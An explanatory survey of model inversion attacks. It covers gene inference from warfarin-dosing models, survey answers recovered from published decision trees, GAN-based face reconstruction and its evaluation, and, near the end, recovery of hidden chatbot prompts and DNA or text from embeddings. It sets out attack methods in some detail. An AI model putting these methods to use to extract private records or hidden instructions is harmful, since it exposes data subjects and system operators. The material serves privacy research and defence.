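# Model inversion attacks and the effect of low explainability on their success

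## What is model inversion, and what does "explainable" mean?

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model, or the answers it returns, to reconstruct private data such as a face, a genetic marker or a figure from someone's bank account. Suppose a bank has trained a model on the records of past borrowers and put it behind a web form. An applicant enters their income, job, existing debts and any missed payments. The service returns a label ("declined"), two confidence scores (0.82 for declining, 0.18 for approving) and an explanation that the debts counted most against the application, followed by a missed payment.

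An outsider might use this service to work out the income of a particular past borrower. Somebody who got hold of another applicant's decision letter might try to work back from the stated reason to the figures on that applicant's form. Both are model inversion. An outsider might also want to find out whether a neighbour ever borrowed from the bank, and a rival lender might want to copy the model. These are different attacks, though people often confuse them with model inversion.

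### What the attacker gets back

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey of the field, give a formal definition. The attacker has some access to a trained model f and some prior knowledge K, and looks for a procedure g that turns the two into an estimate of the training data X:

g(f, K) = X̂, with the distance between X̂ and X as small as possible.

K usually includes auxiliary data, which the attacker already holds and which resembles the private data. For an attack on a face recogniser, this could be a large set of public photographs; for the bank, it could be the borrower's age and job. The definition allows K to be empty, but Zhou and colleagues call that a limiting case, and even the early attacks relied on something like a known name or a few known attributes. The attacker never sees X, so only a researcher who holds the private data can measure the distance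 and tell how well the attack went.

The literature disagrees on how much training data inversion can recover. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, write that inversion lets an adversary "fully reconstruct the training samples". But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, states in its taxonomy of attacks that inversion produces class representatives and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. A class representative is a reconstructed input typical of one label, such as an average likeness of one person, and it need not copy any single record. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) counts both results as inversion.

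What an inversion reveals depends on what the label stands for. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if the members of a class do not look alike, the result of an inversion does not look like the training data either. For example, a picture of a typical "truck" does not expose any particular truck. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) goes further and questions whether inversion violates the privacy of the training data at all, because the recovered features describe a whole class, except where a model is badly overfitted and the class contains nothing beyond the training sample. That objection seems right for trucks but much weaker for faces. In a face recogniser, each label is one person, so a typical picture for that label is a likeness of that person whether or not it matches a training photograph.

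For images, the usual measure of success is *attack accuracy*, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the right person or label. If an attack produces one face for each of 200 people and the classifier identifies 150 of them correctly, attack accuracy is 75%. Many papers also report top-5 accuracy, the share of reconstructions for which the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. The classifier stands in for a human judge, and researchers normally train it on the same private data as the target model, according to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025).

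The classifier used to score reconstructions can be wrong. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, note that it may respond to patterns people cannot see and count a reconstruction as a hit when nobody would recognise the face, and that it may also miss a likeness a person would spot. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) collects examples of confident hits that lack the target's features. Accuracy also doesn't penalise repetition. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a private set of five images, where an attack that recovers all five gets the same accuracy as one that recovers the same image repeatedly.

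### Attacks that resemble inversion

In *attribute inference*, the attacker already knows most of a record and tries to infer one hidden feature. For example, they might know a past borrower's job, debts and loan decision, and want the borrower's income. NIST lists attribute inference as a separate attack. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) count it as partial inversion in *SoK*, their review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Their usage is more practical for tables of personal data, since one hidden column is often the only thing worth stealing. If nine in ten borrowers own their homes, an attacker who always guesses "homeowner" is right 90% of the time without using the model, so attribute inference should be measured by how much it improves on such a guess.

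*Membership inference* is an attack that aims only to determine whether a given record was in the training data. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, gives the example of a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. Models tend to make unusually confident predictions about people whose records they were trained on. An attacker who already has some data about a person can use that excess confidence to infer that the person had been in one of the hospitals that supplied the training data. The attacker recovers no new field of the record, but if the model was trained on patients with HIV or dementia, membership reveals the person's diagnosis.

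*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers. The rival lender submits thousands of invented applications and uses the replies to train a surrogate model, which imitates the bank's model. This exposes the bank's trade secret but need not reveal any borrower's data. However, Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list inversion among the attacks that a successful extraction makes possible. An attacker with a good copy can run computations on it that the bank's web form would not permit.

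### Whose record, and how much access

The definition by Zhou and colleagues covers only training data. Oksuz and colleagues add query records as a second target, and the distinction is important when a model's decisions come with explanations. A *training record* is one person's or item's data that the developers used to train the model. A *query record* is data that a user submits to the finished model. The applicant's form is a query record, and the bank may never train on it. If a thief rebuilds the form from the decision letter, the leak comes from the letter, not from anything the model memorised about the applicant. A safeguard that stops the model from memorising past borrowers would therefore not protect this applicant.

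Oksuz and colleagues also ask anyone describing an attack to identify who sends the query, whose data is at stake and who the attacker is. In the simplest experiments, one party has all three roles. In the stolen-letter case, the applicant sends the query and is also the person whose data is at stake. The attacker may have used the service only to practise on invented applications and learn how reasons relate to inputs.

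Attackers also differ in what they can see:

- With **label-only** access, the attacker of the bank sees "declined" and nothing else. Even this is workable, because the attacker can raise the stated income a little at a time and note where the answer flips.
- **Scores** make the same probing quicker, since a small change in income can move the score even when the label stays put.
- **Scores with an explanation** add the reason, in whatever form the service gives it.
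- **White-box** access means that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute with them directly, for instance because the developer ships the whole model to customers to run on their own machines.

Access that doesn't include the model's parameters is usually called black-box access, although some services also return an internal representation of the input, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a separate interface. Definitions of white-box access also vary. NIST's includes knowledge of the training data, but the ICO's does not. The ICO's definition makes more sense for inversion, because an attacker who already had the training data would have no need to reconstruct it.

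### Kinds of explanation

The bank gave its reason in a sentence of plain English, but such a sentence normally comes from a calculation. Oksuz and colleagues write an explanation as a function of the model, the input and any other resources the explanation method uses, such as a reference set of other people's records. The explanation could in principle reveal information about any of these. Different methods produce quite different kinds of output.

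A *gradient* gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the model's output would change if that feature changed slightly. For an image, this is one number per pixel (or per colour value), and plotting these numbers over the image gives a *saliency map*, a heatmap of the parts that mattered to the decision. Other heatmap methods, such as Grad-CAM, use the network's internal activations and usually give a coarser map. The gradients described here are taken with respect to the input. They differ from the gradients that computers exchange when they train a model jointly, and a separate literature covers attacks on those.

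A *Shapley value* measures how much one feature moved a prediction away from the average prediction. If the average approval score is 0.60 and this applicant's is 0.18, the values must add up to −0.42. They might be −0.30 for the debts, −0.17 for the missed payment, +0.05 for the income and 0 for the job. Each value is the feature's average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. SHAP is the common family of tools for computing or approximating Shapley values.

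LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) sends the model many slightly altered versions of one input and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The weights in the formula are the explanation. LIME needs only query access to the model, so an outsider can run it without the owner's help.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved their loan if their debts had been £4,000 instead of £9,000. Applicants like these explanations because they learn what to change. They also receive a complete second input, just across the boundary between "declined" and "approved".

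*Readable models*, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, are simple enough for a person to follow without a separate explanation. Developers sometimes train one to imitate a complicated model and publish it to explain the original, so the explanation is itself a surrogate model.

### The two meanings of "black box"

So far, "black box" has meant that the attacker has limited access to the model, which is how the ICO and NIST use the term. Writers on explainability use it to mean that everyone has a limited understanding of the model. Ezzeddine (2024), in *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems*, equates the black-box nature of machine-learning models with their lack of transparency. The security company Palo Alto Networks, in *What Is Explainable AI (XAI)?*, likewise contrasts white-box models, whose results people can understand, with black-box models,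 which are hard to explain.

A model can be a black box in either sense without being one in the other. If the bank's model were a scorecard of six questions, its staff could follow every decision, but an outside attacker would still have only the web form. When a developer publishes the parameters of a large neural network, any attacker has white-box access, but even the developer may be unable to readily explain the network's decisions. Readers can therefore take "black-box models are more exposed to inversion" as either of two unrelated claims. It is clearer to use "black-box" only for the attacker's access, and to call a model *opaque* when even its owner cannot readily follow its decisions.

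The term is loose even in the access sense. Oksuz and colleagues complain that papers apply it to a service that returns only a label, one that adds a counterfactual, and one that returns the full gradient. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of inputs such as income and debts, so the gradient of the score is the list of weights. A bank that kept the parameters secret but returned gradients as explanations would reveal the weights with its first answer.

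### Two claims about explanations and attackers

One claim is that opacity helps attackers because defenders cannot see what is happening. Palo Alto Networks names model inversion among the risks that better explainability helps to reduce. Its companion page, *Black Box AI*, gives the general argument that people who cannot see a model's internal workings cannot audit how it reached a decision or detect when its behaviour changes in ways that matter. The worry for the bank is that an attacker could submit a long series of probing applications and the staff, who do not understand the scores, would notice nothing odd. This claim is right only if an explanation would show the staff something about the attack that a plain log of the queries would not.

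The opposing claim is that explanations help attackers because they reveal more than the prediction does. The ICO warns that some methods of making models explainable can unintentionally make privacy attacks easier, though it says the likelihood and severity of this risk are still debated. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) describes how explanations can help with membership inference. They carry statistical information about where an input lies relative to the model's decision boundary, which can expose whether the input was a training record. Testing the claim requires comparing the same attacker's success with and without the explanation, using the same auxiliary data and number of queries.

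Stated this way, the claims do not contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of success and different readers. In the argument from opacity, success means going unnoticed, which depends on what the model's owner can see. In the argument from leakage, success means recovering more of the data with the help of a *released explanation*, meaning information about why a decision was made that goes to someone outside the organisation running the model. A bank could give its own analysts Shapley values for every decision and send applicants only the label. The separation would be imperfect, since internal reports can leak and an outsider with query access can run LIME without the bank's help, but both claims could be true of the same bank.

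## What can be recovered from a classifier, and how?

### A gene inferred from a drug dose

Model inversion got its name from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference, so medical researchers built models that predict a patient's dose from their genes, age, weight and medical history. They published the models but usually kept the patients' records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether an attacker could run such a model in reverse to infer a patient's genes from their dose.

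The data came from 21 sites in nine countries. The records were already public, without identifying details, and the researchers used them as a stand-in for many similar private datasets. They trained a linear model on 2,644 patients and set aside another 853. Their attacker could run the model on any invented patient, and knew the model's typical error and how common each attribute was among the patients. The attacker also knew the target's actual dose, plus either a few basics (age, race, height and weight) or everything in the target's record except the genes.

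The attack tries every possible value of the hidden gene and keeps the one that best explains the dose. Everyone carries two copies of VKORC1, and each copy is of type G or type A, so there are three candidates. Suppose that a patient takes 30 mg a week, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 mg. The attacker fills in the patient's details three times, changing only the gene, and notes the predicted dose each time. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

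| Candidate | Prior probability | Predicted dose | Fit to 30 mg | Prior × fit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.40 | 42 mg | 0.14 | 0.05 | 11% |
| A/G | 0.35 | 33 mg | 0.88 | 0.31 | 60% |
| A/A | 0.25 | 24 mg | 0.61 | 0.15 | 29% |

The fit is the height of the bell curve at the gap between the predicted and actual dose, divided by the curve's peak height. For A/G the gap is 3 mg, which gives exp(−3² / (2 × 6²)) = 0.88. The attacker therefore picks A/G. Without the model, they would have guessed G/G, the most common of the three genotypes.

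In general, the attacker lists every record x that agrees with the known facts and picks the hidden value v with the greatest total weight:

v̂ = argmax over v of Σ err(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

Here y is the known dose, f(x) is the model's prediction, err measures how well the two match, and each p is the frequency of one attribute's value. The sum runs over the candidate records in which the hidden feature equals v. CYP2C9 comes in six combinations, so if the attacker did not know it either, there would be 18 candidates and six weights to add up for each version of VKORC1. Multiplying the frequencies treats the attributes as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues show that this method gives the fewest expected errors for an attacker who has only the separate frequencies, but it can do badly if those frequencies poorly reflect how the attributes occur together.

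For VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant is right 36% of the time, and the attack was right up to 58% of the time. A model trained directly on the patients' records to predict the variant did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model improved on that. The attack can exploit a link between the gene and the dose only if a linear model can capture it.

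The attack on VKORC1 was also about three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. The difference persisted across 100 re-splits of the data, so the model did leak some information about its training records. But the attack would have achieved most of its gain over guessing even on a patient the model had never seen, because most of that gain came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose, which the model was built to describe.

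### Survey answers from a published decision tree

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked models on BigML, an online service whose customers train decision trees on their own data and can share them with other users. A decision tree runs a record through a series of tests and returns the most common label among the training records that followed the same path.

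One tree was trained on 332 usable responses to a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight about how Americans like their steak. The other was trained on 16,127 responses to a US survey on marital happiness. In the steak survey, the attacker tried to infer whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. In the marriage survey, the attacker tried to infer whether a respondent had admitted to watching an X-rated film in the past year. In both cases, the attacker knew most of the person's other answers.

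With black-box access, the attacker used the 2014 method and took the measure of fit from the tree's published error table. This needed four queries per person for the steak survey and two for the marriage survey. With white-box access, the attacker could also download the tree, which listed how many training records had followed each path. If the known answers leave two paths open, one for cheaters and one for everyone else, those counts show how many respondents took each.

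About 57 people in the steak survey had admitted to cheating. The published percentages work out at 14 people named by the black-box attack, 12 of them correctly, while the white-box attack named 12 and was right about all of them. In the marriage survey, about three in five of the black-box attack's accusations were wrong. The white-box attack again made no false accusations, but it found only 0.7% of the people who had answered "yes", or roughly 20 individuals. (The figures for this survey don't quite fit together. An attack with no false accusations cannot be less accurate overall than always answering "no", yet the paper gives 80.3% for the attack and 82.0% for always answering "no".)

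Both attacks were much weaker against people whose answers were not used to train the tree, with precision as much as 70 percentage points lower. Unlike in the warfarin study, the attacks mainly endangered the people who supplied the training data, because the path counts describe those respondents.

### Faces from a recogniser

The same paper contains the first attack on a face recogniser. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained three recognisers on a set of 400 black-and-white photographs, ten of each of 40 people, holding back three per person. The simplest was a softmax regression, which scores each person with a weighted sum of the pixels. The second was a neural network with one hidden layer, and the third was a deeper network that compresses the image before classifying it.

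The attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the model's labels, and wants to reconstruct their face. Each image has about 10,300 pixels, so trying every possible image is infeasible. Instead, the attacker starts with a blank image and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score for that name. The attacker then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeats this for up to 5,000 steps. Computing these effects directly requires white-box access.

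To judge the results, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not shown. For the softmax model, the workers were right 75% of the time overall and identified the target in up to 87% of the line-ups that included them. Random guessing would have been right a little under 20% of the time. The hidden-layer network produced only a faint outline of a face and the deeper network a blur, but the workers still did at least twice as well as chance. The line-up photographs of the target were not from the training set, so the test measured whether a reconstruction looked like the person, not whether it matched a training photograph.

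### Inversion as a search

Since then, most work on images has treated inversion as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the input x to which the target model gives the highest probability of the chosen label y:

x̂ = argmin over x of −log P(y | x)

In model inversion, the attacker holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the data, which is the reverse of what a developer does in training.

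On deep networks, a search over raw pixels mostly produces noise. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *The Secret Revealer*. First, a deep network's score has many local peaks, so a search that only moves uphill soon gets stuck on a minor one. Second, nothing in the formula requires x to look like a face. A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. The network has trained only on photographs, so its scores for static are largely arbitrary and sometimes very high.

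*SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) systematically compares ten attacks. The images it shows from the 2015 method look like random noise, but a classifier assigns each of them to the intended label with more than 90% confidence.

One remedy is to add penalties that push the search towards natural-looking images. DeepDream, which Google first developed to visualise what networks respond to, penalises images with too much variation between pixels. DeepInversion also uses the running means and variances of internal signals that many networks store in their batch-normalisation layers during training. It searches for images that produce the same values. Wen and colleagues tested how much these stored statistics matter by training a face recogniser without updating them. They measured the results by Fréchet inception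 distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. For a model trained on 20,000 faces, the FID between DeepInversion's images and the training set rose from 235 to 312. Some of the leak therefore comes from the stored statistics, which an attacker who sees only the model's scores would not have.

The more successful remedy is to search only among realistic images. The generative model-inversion attack, or GMI, of Zhang and colleagues works in two stages. In the first, the attacker collects public photographs of other people and trains a generative adversarial network on them. This consists of a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which scores how real an image looks. An extra term in the training rewards the generator if different values of z lead to images that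 the target network can tell apart. In the second stage, the attacker leaves the generator alone and searches over z:

ẑ = argmin over z of −D(G(z)) − λ log P(y | G(z))

The first term keeps the image realistic and the second makes it resemble the target person. The weight λ, set to 100 in these experiments, controls the balance between them. The attacker runs five 1,500-step searches from different random starting points and keeps the result with the highest probability for the target's label.

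The public and private photographs show different people, so the generator can provide only general knowledge of faces, and anything specific to the target has to come from the model under attack. Zhang and colleagues report that, on a face recogniser trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, their attack improved identification accuracy by about 75% over the existing method. They also argue that more accurate models are inherently more vulnerable to inversion.

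Later attacks mostly refine one of the two stages. KEDMI has the target model label the public photographs before training the generator, and searches for a distribution of images per person instead of a single image. PLGMI goes further by training a generator that takes the label as an input, so that each person gets a separate search space. Plug & Play Attacks (PPA) uses a ready-made generator of high-resolution faces, which the attacker can reuse against different targets. LOMMA changes the second stage by running the search against several models at once, so that the image does not overfit to any one of them. IF-GMI adjusts the generator's internal signals as well as its input.

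A realistic face may come from the attack's generator rather than from the target model. Wen and colleagues tested this by training a face recogniser on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs with a small black square in the bottom-right corner. The square appeared clearly in the images recovered by GMI and DeepInversion. Ordinary public faces have no such square, so at least these two attacks were extracting something from the target model. The other attacks they tried on this model, including some that produce realistic faces, did not reproduce the square clearly.

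### Working from scores or labels alone

All these searches use the gradient, and computing it requires white-box access. An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the scores change, which takes about two queries per pixel. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried this on their face recognisers. For the softmax model, the attack took about a minute and produced faces that looked identical to those from the white-box attack, but rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made them unrecognisable. For the larger networks, each step needed about 20,600 queries. A single face took about 3,100 steps, or roughly 64 million queries, and they estimated that one run would take 50 to 80 days.

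With a generator, the attacker needs far fewer queries because they only have to vary the numbers in z. If z has 100 numbers, each step takes about 200 queries, and 1,500 steps take about 300,000.

An attacker who can see scores can also train a decoder to turn them back into photographs. The attacker submits auxiliary photographs to the target model, records the scores for each, and trains the decoder on these pairs. Wen and colleagues call this attack Inv-Alignment. It needs one query per auxiliary photograph, and after that the attacker can decode any set of scores without contacting the service. These can include scores from a photograph that somebody else submitted, so the attack can expose query records as well as training records. Its pictures are poor, though. On a recogniser trained on 20,000 CelebA faces, its FID was 358, compared with 85 for the white-box attack PLGMI.

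When an attacker sees only labels, a small change to the image usually leaves the output the same. BREP-MI (boundary-repulsion model inversion) therefore tests larger changes. It starts from a generated face that the model already labels as the target person, tests several points at a fixed distance around the current z, and moves away from those that get a different label. Once every point gets the target's label, it increases the distance. This moves the search deep inside the region that belongs to the target, where a typical likeness should be. Each point takes one query, so an attacker who tests 32 points per step for 1,000 steps would use 32,000 queries, in addition to those needed to find a starting face.

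The attacker can also use the target's answers to train a surrogate model, then run a white-box attack on the surrogate. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can reconstruct any number of people without further queries. Wen and colleagues compared attacks on a surrogate with the same attacks on the original. Several attacks, especially the strongest, did better on the original, and the gap was wider on harder data. A surrogate trained only on answers learns to imitate the target's decisions, but it may not capture all the information about the training data that the target's parameters contain.

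These methods don't require an explanation of the model's decisions, and they work whether or not the owner understands the model. But even the more efficient ones send thousands of queries to the service, which a plain log would record.

### A likeness or a record?

A search for the input that best fits a label does not favor any particular training record, so it normally returns a class representative. For faces, this representative is a likeness that exposes the person, but individual photographs would also reveal the person's hairstyles, accessories and expressions, as *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* points out.

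To measure how many individual records an attack recovers, Wen and colleagues have the attacker produce as many images as the training set contains, then match each one to the nearest training image with the same label. They call the share of training images with at least one match the *coverage*. For a recogniser trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs, coverage by pixel distance was 32% for GMI, 15% for KEDMI and 14% for PLGMI. None of the ten attacks tested reproduced the training set exactly. The percentages overstate how much was recovered, because the nearest training image counts as a match however different it looks.

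High attack accuracy does not imply high coverage. In the sample-level evaluation, the target models were trained on about 51,000 photographs of 1,000 people from the UMDFaces dataset, and the attacker had white-box access. Coverage was defined somewhat differently here, by comparing images' features. Against one network, PPA reached an attack accuracy of 97.7% with a coverage of 0.32. Against an older network, AlexNet, its accuracy was only 54.0%, but coverage was almost the same at 0.30. Most of the training photographs had no match, and these tended to be the more complex ones. Retraining the attacker's generator to produce more varied faces raised coverage of the first network to 0.39, while accuracy, the standard measure, stayed at 97.7%.

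The number of training photographs per person also affects how closely reconstructions resemble the originals. Wen and colleagues trained recognisers on six sets of between 1,000 and 20,000 CelebA photographs. They measured memorisation as the drop in a model's chance of labelling an image correctly when that image is left out of training. This score fell from 1.00 for the smallest set to 0.30 for the largest. They then took 1,000 photographs that were in all six sets, picked the closest reconstruction from each model, and asked GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, which of the six looked most like the original. Among PLGMI's reconstructions, the one from the smallest training set won the majority vote for 325 photographs, and the one from the largest won for 68.

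The paper concludes that models that memorise more are more vulnerable. But the smallest training set seems to have had about one photograph per person, and in that case a typical likeness of the person is the same as a copy of the training record. So the experiment supports a narrower claim, that individual records are exposed when each label has few of them. FID gave the opposite ranking, improving from 128 for the smallest set to 85 for the largest, presumably because it measures the overall statistics of a set of images and not whether any one of them matches a real photograph.

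Inversion recovered more from models that started from general pre-training. Wen and colleagues compared a recogniser trained from scratch on 1,000 photographs with one that had first been trained on other images. GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the pre-trained model for 989 of the 1,000 targets. They suggest that pre-training already captures what images have in common, so further training captures the details of the new ones. Many developers build classifiers this way, often with small private datasets.

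Other attacks aim directly at individual records. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* relies on a mathematical result about certain simple networks trained to tell two classes apart. Under idealised training, the final parameters are a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one training record, so an attacker with white-box access can search for records whose terms add up to those parameters. This can recover actual training images where those conditions hold. But Wen and colleagues found that it did badly on the much larger CelebA recognisers, with coverage below 1% by pixel distance for all but the smallest training set.

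### How many reconstructions are good likenesses?

Attack accuracy has been criticized even as a measure of likeness. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* argues that many of its false positives occur because the scoring classifier is trained on the same photographs, and for the same task, as the target model. Adversarial features, which are patterns that raise the target's confidence but mean nothing to people, often fool a second network trained this way.

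To test this, the researchers took PPA's reconstructions from a recogniser trained on FaceScrub, another set of celebrity photographs, and kept only those that did not look like the target person. The scoring classifier still accepted 89% of them as the target. To check whether the classifier was lenient in general, the researchers also gave it ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the dataset, and it accepted 0.9% of them as the person named.

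They then re-scored 27 combinations of attack, target model and data with a different judge, Google's multimodal language model Gemini 2.0. They gave it each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. Selected results, all for white-box attacks, are below. The auxiliary data are the public images used to train the attacker's generator. FFHQ contains ordinary portrait photographs, MetFaces contains faces from works of art, and "CelebA (other people)" contains photographs of people not in the private set.

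| Attack | Private data | Target network | Auxiliary data | Standard attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | ResNet18 | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | ResNet18 | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | ResNet18 | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | VGG16 | CelebA (other people) | 73.1% | 69.5% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | VGG16 | CelebA (other people) | 90.1% | 79.9% |
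| PLGMI | CelebA | VGG16 | CelebA (other people) | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | VGG16 | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

Gemini accepted fewer than 80% of the reconstructions in each of the 27 cases. Its verdicts also depended far more on the auxiliary data than the standard measure did. With a generator trained on works of art, IF-GMI still scored 72.5% by the standard measure, but Gemini accepted almost none of the reconstructions. The threat to a real system therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can find public images that closely resemble the private ones. This is easy for faces but may be much harder for other images, such as scans of a rare disease.

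The choice of judge can also change which models look safest. By attack accuracy, the standard measure, PPA was less successful against a recogniser built on a network called MaxViT than against one built on ResNet18 (79.5% versus 91.4%), but by Gemini's verdicts it was slightly more successful (30.2% versus 28.4%). Relying on attack accuracy could therefore lead someone to misjudge which of two models is more exposed, whether the models differ in architecture or in how easily people can understand them.

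KEDMI's two scores are close largely by coincidence. The standard classifier accepted 75% of the KEDMI faces that Gemini accepted and 70% of those that Gemini rejected. Most of the other cases are similar, so the classifier's result for a particular face is very weak evidence of whether Gemini would recognise it.

Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and Gemini was compared with them on the 215 where at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the likenesses that people accepted, but it also accepted between 15% and 23% of those that people rejected, depending on the comparison, so its figures may still overstate the attacks' success. The standard classifier accepted 43.7% of the faces that people rejected, well below the 70% to 95% error rate that the same paper gives for undefended FaceScrub models with Gemini as the judge. The human sample was small and left out the doubtful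 cases, which may account for some of the difference. Until somebody repeats the comparison with more human judges, the standard scores are best read as upper estimates, and how much too high they are remains unknown.

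## What can be recovered from language models and embeddings?

Inverting a language model usually means using what it computed to recover the text somebody gave it. A face recogniser has a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can pick a label and search for the image that fits it best, but a language model has no such list. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

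Suppose the bank adds a chatbot to its website. The developers train it on old correspondence and give it hidden instructions, including the rules for offering a customer a lower rate. The bank also stores customers' letters as *embeddings* so that the chatbot can look things up. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. An attacker might want the old correspondence, the hidden instructions, another customer's message to the chatbot, or the text of the embedded letters. Only the old correspondence consists of training records, while the rest is text that a model processed after its training, like a classifier's query records.

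### Recovering a prompt from the model's output

A prompt is everything the model reads before it replies, including any hidden instructions. The probabilities for the next token depend on all of it. For example, if a bank's hidden instructions mention mortgages, the word "mortgage" may become slightly more likely even in reply to a greeting. The model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so the full list can contain many small clues about the prompt.

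To use these clues, an attacker runs the model on many known prompts, records the probabilities, and trains a second model to reconstruct the prompts from them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, credit this method to Morris and colleagues (2023). Nazir and colleagues (2025) recovered more prompts exactly by using the probabilities from a series of steps. Other researchers have inferred prompts from the reply text alone, but only approximately. None of these methods guarantees an exact result.

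### Turning an embedding back into its input

People can't read a document by looking at its embedding, and organisations sometimes treat this as a form of privacy. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) lists several kinds of system that rely on it, including services that return embeddings and systems that split a model between a phone and a server.

The usual attack trains a decoder, much as Inv-Alignment does for a classifier's scores. The attacker runs public texts through the embedding model, trains the decoder to reproduce each text from its embedding, and then gives it a stolen embedding. If M is the embedding model, A is the decoder and R measures the difference between two texts, the attacker trains A to minimize R(x, A(M(x))) across the public texts x. The attacker never has to contact the system that held the stolen embedding, but must be able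 to run or query the same embedding model.

An attacker can also improve a decoder's first guess. In a method called Vec2Text, the attacker repeatedly computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen embedding, and has a trained model correct the text. Another method, GEIA, generates the text directly from the embedding.

### DNA sequences from their embeddings

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) tests this attack on DNA, which is in effect text written in four letters. Biologists use large models trained on many genomes to turn DNA fragments into embeddings, then train smaller models on the embeddings. In the paper's scenario, one institution sends another the embeddings of its DNA fragments, each with a label, and an attacker intercepts them. The paper points to research projects that compute such embeddings, but not to any service that releases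 patients' embeddings.

They tested DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2). Each model computes an internal list of numbers for every token in a DNA fragment. They averaged these lists into one per fragment, with 768 numbers for DNABERT-2, 1,024 for NTv2 and 4,096 for Evo 2. They then trained one decoder per model on fragments of the human reference genome, at 14 lengths between 10 and 100 letters. For each length, they collected one to four million fragments and held out 50,000 for testing.

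The measure of success was similarity, based on the number of single-letter edits needed to turn the reconstruction into the original. A similarity of 0.68 on a 100-letter fragment means about 32 edits. Random letters scored between 0.34 and 0.44, depending on the fragment's length.

NTv2's similarity stayed above 0.90 for fragments of up to 40 letters. Evo 2's similarity was poor at 10 letters but almost perfect at 15, and it stayed above 0.90 up to 50. Kreuer and colleagues suspect that the way Evo 2 handles the ends of a sequence distorts very short fragments, but they did not test this.

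Another experiment tested whether an attacker could identify the person whose DNA had been embedded. The attacker received embeddings of 25-letter fragments from one of 1,000 people in a public genome collection, reconstructed the fragments, compared them with all 1,000 genomes, and picked the closest overall match. The last two columns of the table show how many fragments the attacker needed to pick the right person 99% of the time, using places in the genome where people commonly differ.

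| Model | Similarity at 10 letters | Similarity at 100 letters | Fragments needed, locations known | Fragments needed, locations unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv2 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 32 | 128 |
| Evo 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32 | 64 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 256 | not reached |

The attacker needed 512 fragments from random but known locations for NTv2 and Evo 2, and 4,096 for DNABERT-2. An attacker who can do this already has the person's genome, so they learn the link between that person and the label, which could be a diagnosis.

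The DNABERT-2 result is perhaps the most worrying. Its reconstructions were not much better than random letters, yet 256 of them were enough to identify someone, because small correct details add up over many fragments. Embeddings from the model's earlier layers were also easier to invert. The figures for NTv2 and Evo 2 may be too low, since their decoders were still improving when training stopped. The last two columns are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored matches differently when the locations were unknown.

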